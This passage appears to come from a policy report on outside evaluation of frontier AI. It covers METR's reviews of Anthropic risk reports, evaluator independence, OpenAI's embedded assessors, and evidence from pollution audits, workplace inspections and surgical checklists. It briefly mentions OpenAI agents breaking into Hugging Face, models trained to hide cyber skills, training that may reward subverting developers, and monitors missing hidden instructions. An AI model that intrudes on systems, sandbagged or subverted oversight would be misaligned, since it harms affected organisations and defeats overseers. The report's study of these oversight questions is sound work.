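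#### A survey of 16 people

The second and third reviews both criticise how Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy, so it relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

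METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% counted as evidence of low risk.
- The survey announced that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have influenced the answers.
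- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and they may have felt pressure to change their minds.
- People often judge AI's effect on their own work badly, as METR had found in earlier research.

One of the five had also never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. METR considered the published summary a significant error because it counted a missing answer as a no. METR had written in its own March review that all five people changed their answers, and learned otherwise only when it received more detail for the next review. An outside reviewer that sees only a developer's summary can therefore repeat the developer's mistake.

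Publishing the protocol first would have prevented most of this. Anthropic could have said in advance whom it would contact again, and asked for a percentage instead of offering broad categories.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its reports in response. In the first review, METR's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, although some of the later objections were new. METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor objections after Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report. It also dropped 1 of each from the May review because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. For both 2026 reports, METR published reviews of the original and the revision, and it recommends that readers use the review of the original. This is good practice because readers can see what the developer got wrong before anyone checked, and an appendix explains how the two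 reviews differ.

These counts measure improvements to a document. METR also recommended changes in practice, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of its use to nearly all of it. Such changes would reduce risk more than improving the document would, but METR can drop an objection from its list even if Anthropic makes none of them.

#### Agreement that depended on outside evidence

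METR agreed with Anthropic's report because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it doing so. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report's original version, so its agreement was not an endorsement of that evidence. In March, it had also given some weight to the weeks since release without a major incident.

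This is better evidence about ability than about rare disasters. Many customers would like a model that can automate research, so someone would probably have noticed if Opus 4.6 could do it. But as with the waterworks controller, a few months without an incident are weak evidence about rare failures. Nobody has this evidence before release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model. It also doesn't exist for a model that only the developer's staff use.

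METR had more information for the second of its two latest reviews than for the first. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". In November, METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

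That disagreement matters in practice because a company uses such a threshold to decide when it needs to do more. But the public can't fully judge who is right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. METR at least tells readers about the gap, so they know they are relying on its judgement.

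### Checking a secret test

Outsiders can't examine even the questions in a secret test. But secrecy prevents deliberate cheating and keeps the questions from accidentally ending up in a model's training data. METR guards against such accidents by adding a unique string of characters to some of its published reviews, so that developers can find the documents and leave them out of training data. This depends on developers' cooperation, and it wouldn't make it safe to publish a test that reveals how to attack a power grid.

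An evaluator can keep a test secret and still prove that nobody changed it. Before testing, the evaluator saves the questions and pass mark in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so an auditor who later sees the file can check that its hash matches the published one. This would reveal a changed pass mark, but it doesn't show that the questions were good.

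The NSA's director has a role both in setting the threshold for the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 and in deciding which models meet it. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that no outside experts are in a position to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

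The centres Liu chose already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity, so they could examine classified questions. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

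The centres would be less independent of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, and these do help with getting access. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A centre that wanted another contract might hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed. Congress could reduce this pressure by having the assessors send it a classified copy of their findings.

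Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under contract. Whether it is manageable depends on what the centres check. The government's early access lasts at most 30 days, and an independent evaluation under the AEF-1 standard often needs at least four weeks. If a centre waited for the NSA to finish and then repeated the evaluation, it would almost certainly miss the deadline. The centre could avoid delaying any release by validating the benchmark before any model arrived, and checking it again only when the NSA changed the questions or a new kind of model made them out of date.

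Every organisation that holds the questions is another place they could leak from. For illustration, if each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, going from one holder to five would raise the total risk from 2% to almost 10%. Attackers are interested in evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The NSA could limit the risk by using one centre instead of four and keeping the questions on its own computers.

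The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. METR wrote all five of the reviews described above, and it says it lacks expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has also approached other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. The research centres would add people with security clearances and cyber expertise, whom the nonprofits mostly lack. But fewer people know both how to attack a network and how to elicit a model's full ability, and AI companies want to hire them too.

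The assessor could still show the public how well the benchmark works without revealing any questions. It could give the NSA ten models, some trained to hide strong cyber skills, and publish how many the benchmark identified correctly. If the benchmark found only half of the skilled models, Congress and the public would know not to rely on a "not covered" result.

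## How independent can an evaluator be of the company it evaluates?

Evaluators who examine an AI company closely usually do so at its invitation. METR found mistakes in Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic showed it material that most outsiders never see, and Anthropic could withdraw that access. People call METR independent, but they also use the word for a consultancy that does business with a developer and for a government institute whose staff answer to a minister. Readers can judge these arrangements more easily by asking about each source of influence separately.

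### Six questions to ask about an evaluator

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's chatbot sends the hospital a favourable report from an outside evaluator. Before relying on it, the hospital should ask:

- Who paid for the work?
- Who chose the evaluator?
- Who decided what to investigate?
- What could the evaluator see?
- How much time did it have?
- Who decided what to publish?

An evaluator that hopes for another contract from the company has a reason to be lenient. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. An unpaid evaluator also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it needs access to next year's model.

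The choice of evaluator matters most when the company also controls publication. Suppose the chatbot has a dangerous fault and any competent evaluator has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that hires one evaluator and has to publish the result has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires three who work separately and publishes only the report it likes best, its chance of a clean report rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This is true even if all three evaluators are honest, and the hospital would never hear about the other two reports.

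*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around like this. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between AI companies and auditing firms in either direction.

An evaluator can also answer the wrong question truthfully. If the company asks only whether the chatbot insults patients, even a thorough report won't cover wrong doses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

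### What a reader has to take on trust

Even an unrestricted auditor relies partly on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much. They describe what auditors can do at each level, which limits how confident a reader can be.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | That the information is accurate and complete, and that the rest of the company works as it claims |
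| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The statements they could not check, and that nobody set out to deceive them |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | That the company has not carefully hidden something important |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception large enough to matter | That the auditors are competent and honest, and that nothing important has changed since |

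Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 is the highest level any audit now reaches, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so readers of today's audits cannot rule out that the company misled the auditors.

A company can mislead an auditor without intending to. If METR had accepted Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on its model's written reasoning, it would have repeated an unintentional mistake.

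Audits also go out of date, for instance when a developer replaces the model inside a product. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when one of those conditions is no longer met.

The paper has nearly 50 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the levels less useful, but it is a reason to ask who would check the auditors. The paper proposes giving that job to a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

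### Access to the model

Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. To fill the gap, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

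An evaluator with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model and retrain it. The extra access can change an evaluation's result. If a model answers a question about a virus badly, retraining it may show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

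Information from the developer helps an evaluator decide where to look. If the developer shares its test results and explains how its filters work, the evaluator doesn't have to spend a week rediscovering a weakness the developer already knows about. The evaluator can also check whether the developer tested the model it is releasing or some other version.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

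| Level | Access and information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

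These levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AALs describe how much confidence the evaluator's conclusions deserve. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and still know nothing about how the company monitors its own staff's use of that model.

A single level can also hide uneven access. A developer might give an evaluator full access to the model for three days, or let it only send prompts but share hundreds of internal documents. The hospital would learn more from a report that described model access, information and time separately.

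### Too little time

SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, though an independent evaluation often needs 20 under the AEF-1 standard. Such short access was not unusual. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it already has. With more time, it can design tests for the particular model, repeat the ones that gave odd results, and fix bugs in its own software. It is then less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

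SecureBio disclosed the lost day and the reduced scope, so readers can give its findings less weight. Without the disclosure, they might have assumed it had tested everything it planned to.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including enough technical access to assess what the evaluator is studying. But no developer has to meet them. An evaluator's main recourse is to refuse the work, and then perhaps nobody outside the company tests the model before release. Four days of testing may be better than none, provided that the evaluator says how little it could do.

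### Evaluators with other ties to the company

Anthropic has taken on Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded assessor (one that works inside the company). Accenture also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, so a harsh finding could cost it more than the assessment brings in. This doesn't show that its findings will be biased, and large firms often keep their assessors apart from the staff who sell to the same client. But readers need to know how large the other business is and whether the assessors' pay depends on it.

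METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on them for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), companies could decide whether METR disclosed their non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control. Suppose METR had learned in confidence that a company's monitoring software missed half of the attacks in a test. The company could have kept that figure out of the report, but it could not have stopped METR from writing that it had little confidence in the monitoring. Readers would have seen METR's honest opinion without the evidence for it.

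This arrangement is much better than letting the company edit the conclusions. But it works only as long as readers trust METR, and they have fewer ways to check whether METR deserves that trust when the important evidence stays private.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The most detailed public argument about an evaluator's independence began with Anthropic's pledge, in September 2026, to host independent evaluators with access like its employees'. Anthropic made the pledge after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

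OpenAI had recently let outsiders in for a shorter visit. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

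Two proposals that autumn gave some idea of what employee-like access could mean. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on 21 September, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Assessors would examine at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. In October, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

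#### The agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
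| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions an evaluator works under. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, the models' unedited reasoning, many records of past training and testing, and selected internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide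 it.

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings.

Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027 and the details are not final, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI now, even though OpenAI isn't paying it.

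Apollo's six assessors can use relevant code and data, query intermediate versions of models and see the rewards those models received in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may consult, though Apollo can suggest names.

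Zvi reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless it confirms the information independently or gets a formal attestation from the company. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistaken claims by employees, but it can also keep a true and damaging statement private if Apollo can't confirm it and OpenAI won't attest to it.

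Goodfire's position is the hardest to judge. Its researchers will analyse models' internals, which could give them a deeper view of the models than the other three firms will have. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own staff. Zvi thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire is evidently willing to say no to OpenAI even when offered that much money, but helping a developer debug its models is a different job from telling the public whether they are safe.

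#### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, she says that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees "help you find your blind spots".

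If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives an employee who wants to report a problem quietly a good reason not to try. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the arrangements. They had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI apparently fired them on the grounds that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified, and the three have a grievance against the company. But Zvi is probably right that the firings will make other employees more careful about what they say to assessors.

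Besides access, Zvi also criticises the choice of questions, because none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could do excellent work without finding out, for example, whether OpenAI runs the tests it has promised to run before a release.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

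These answers are reasonable for a pilot, because six weeks of work on selected tests can still reveal a faulty one. But the answers don't explain how the arrangements meet Altman's pledge, since an OpenAI employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI's announcement links the assessments to the White House Accord, which calls for much less.

#### The dispute with Apollo

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had meant to give. He also said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men.

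Infobae reports Chen as saying that the assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, that they have contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. OpenAI assigned that run to METR in its November announcement. If Chen means that Apollo has access only to this run, two of the four organisations would be studying the same part of the same model's training.

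How serious this limit is depends on whether it is temporary. Apollo planned to work in two stages, first examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. One training run would be a sensible start, but for that first stage alone OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which sounds like more than one model.

Even if Apollo sees only one training run, it could find an example of training that rewarded subversion, which would disprove the claim that none did. But a clean result would cover only that run. Apollo also wants to find out whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which training records can't show. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

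Neither side has shown enough for outsiders to decide who is right. Infobae notes that neither has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, and that OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement is inaccurate. Apollo could settle part of the question by publishing a list of what it asked for and when, as Transluce intends to do in its report. As of 5 December, the talks were still going on.

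The dispute does show that Apollo was willing to criticise OpenAI in public less than three weeks into the pilot, even though it has worked with OpenAI for years and published research with it. Apollo could make the criticism partly because it had kept the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

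### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, and some governments can demand access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can in some circumstances evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Transluce, by contrast, can complain to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

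The American and British institutes don't have that power. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. A developer that disliked a finding could offer less access next time, so these institutes have the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

Government evaluators also depend on politicians. The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute became less free to choose their questions when the government ruled out a focus on bias. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, but ABC News reported in November that it had staff who answered to the White House and had stopped publishing its research. A government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign competitors, or that uses their models, may not welcome a report that one of those models is dangerous. So an evaluator can be completely independent of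 OpenAI and still be unable to publish a finding that OpenAI would dislike.

According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government shouldn't lead oversight because it lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. The shortage of experts is real, but it affects the nonprofits too, and a government could hire some of the same people or pay for their work. OpenAI also has an interest in who evaluates its models, because it has more control over evaluators it invites than over government inspectors.

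Lawsuits can also produce evidence. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so the state's lawyers may get internal messages that none of the four assessors can read. This process is slow, and the lawyers are looking for violations of the law rather than the most likely cause of the next accident. The threat of lawsuits may also make companies more reluctant to let assessors write things down.

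### Secrets and unwelcome findings

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things from evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can study a safety filter closely will learn how to get past it, and that detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

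Banks and drug regulators already use remedies for most of these risks. A company can give an evaluator a temporary account that closes automatically, limit it to the files the work requires, record every file the evaluator opens and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably make deeper access safe enough, though they take staff time to set up. Some newer tools would let an evaluator run tests without seeing the company's secrets, but they are still too inefficient for large models.

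Embedded assessors already work under many of these controls. Apollo's team uses OpenAI's equipment and keeps a record of formal conversations with staff. These precautions weaken the security argument for hiding all of Slack from them. OpenAI could still fairly exclude messages about lawsuits, medical leave and pay, but it could let assessors read the channels where engineers discuss incidents and failed tests.

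Redactions are harder to judge when a finding is both dangerous to publish and embarrassing. Suppose Apollo discovers that OpenAI's monitoring software misses instructions that a model hides in computer code. OpenAI would have a security reason to redact this, since an attacker could use it, and would also want to avoid the embarrassment. Apollo's agreement forbids OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, but a reader who sees only the redacted report can't tell which reason mattered.

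Computer security researchers deal with a similar problem by delaying publication. They privately tell a company about a flaw, give it a set period, often 90 days, to fix it, and then publish. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include "responsible disclosure periods". A period with a fixed end date gives the company time to protect people before the public gets the finding, but if the company can keep extending the period, it can withhold the finding indefinitely, much as it could by redacting it.

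A fixed delay would also be better than the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models. OpenAI understandably wants to keep competitors from learning what its next model can do. But it set up these assessments to examine models during training and internal use, and under the current terms the public will learn nothing from Transluce about models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI could let Transluce publish those results when it releases the model, or after six months if it never does.

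## When has inspection reduced harm in other fields?

Inspectors have checked factories, workplaces and operating theatres for long enough that researchers can measure whether harm fell as a result. It fell in some cases, but in others people filed reports or ticked boxes and harm hardly changed.

### Why organisations keep checks that do not work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organisation needs the approval of regulators, funders and the public, and can win it by adopting the procedures they expect. If the procedures get in the way of daily work, staff complete them for outsiders and go on working as before.

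For years, the environmental regulator in Gujarat thought factories' audit reports were too inaccurate to use and barely looked at them. The state's High Court had ordered highly polluting factories in 1996 to hire an auditor every year, and a factory that filed no report risked closure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator never followed them up, but they lost. The audits continued even though regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

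Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't observe the work, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to check. Suppose an auditor visits the hospital to review how staff supervise its chatbot. She finds that a manager has signed the complaints log every Friday for a year, so she reports that supervision is working, even though the manager could have signed the log without reading any complaints.

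In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what people do in the name of safety from whether the job itself is safe. A site manager might spend an hour writing a risk assessment for a trench. The document may satisfy the client and the insurer, but the trench is just as likely to collapse unless somebody props up the walls. Writing the assessment could still help if it reminds the manager to order the props. The adviser who supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports was also doing safety work, but it didn't make the aircraft any safer.

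These accounts explain how a check can stay in use without working, but not how often that happens, which someone would have to find out by measuring the harm.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with Gujarat's regulator to test a different kind of audit. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

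- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but when engineers repeated the measurements, only 56% were. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of factories just under the limit, where false readings would attract little attention, but the engineers found only 19% there. Under the new system, the overall gap between the auditors' figures and the engineers' shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one,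 so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

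The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports therefore led to these measures mainly for the worst polluters, which were the factories that cleaned up.

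A few factories with extreme readings account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The researchers also tested the four changes only as a package, which is a bigger weakness for anyone who wants to copy the reform. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing was not randomised. Two years may also be too short to show whether the engineers would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

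The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about how much damage the pollution does.

### Random workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, sends its own inspectors to workplaces, some of which it picks at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these randomly picked workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one.

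HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* reports that injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These modest gains for each employer add up to a large one across a state. The researchers found no evidence that inspections cost jobs or sales, or put employers out of business.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) likened the analysis to that of a clinical trial. This is slightly generous, because although the inspectors visited randomly chosen workplaces, the researchers chose the comparison group by matching, so the two groups could still have differed in some unnoticed way. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a summary of the study, explains that the researchers compared how each group changed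 over time. This removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stayed constant.

The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so they leave out injuries that nobody claimed for. The study would overstate the benefit if inspections led some employers to discourage claims, and understate it if inspections made workers more willing to claim.

### The surgical checklist

Surgical teams use a checklist to check their own work. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. The team stops at three points in an operation to confirm them aloud, including who the patient is, where to cut, whether the patient has had antibiotics and whether anyone has left a sponge inside.

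*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Thousands of hospitals adopted the idea. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined patient outcomes there. Both studies compared patients before and after their hospitals introduced the checklist.

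| | Eight-city study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Statistically significant? | Both falls | Neither fall |

The checklist may have slightly reduced deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the small fall was real and the checklist caused it, about 60 fewer people died in three months of surgery, which would be well worth the trouble. But the interval rules out an effect close to the eight-city result, where deaths fell by almost half.

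How the hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of the difference. In the eight-city study, each hospital had a local leader, the support of its managers and a full-time data collector. The researchers visited the hospitals and told each one where its practice fell short before it started using the checklist. In Ontario, hospitals adopted the checklist quickly, and the ministry did not require formal team training. But a lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals there ran an educational programme or made some other special effort.

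Surgical teams may also have used the checklist less than they said. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In these reports, the ministry was counting what Rae and Provan call safety work. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations, and where deaths fell only among the patients whose teams completed it. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, since a team is more likely to skip it when a patient is already close to death. But the 39% figure does show how far real use can differ from official use.

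The eight hospitals also had more room to improve than Ontario's. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Ontario's hospitals were probably more like the four in rich countries, where the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The eight-city study may have overstated the benefit because it had no comparison group. At one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after. Better teamwork, which the researchers did not measure, might explain the drop, or staff might have taken more care because they knew a study was under way. Results were much the same whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the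 study either way.

The Ontario study had no comparison group either. But surgery tends to get safer over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

We can't tell from the two studies which explanation matters most. Their results are consistent with the idea that a checklist helps when a team uses it to catch things it would otherwise miss, and helps much less when a hospital's main duty is to report that it used one.

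### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these examples to an AI evaluation. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

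The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer could still face a discrimination claim.

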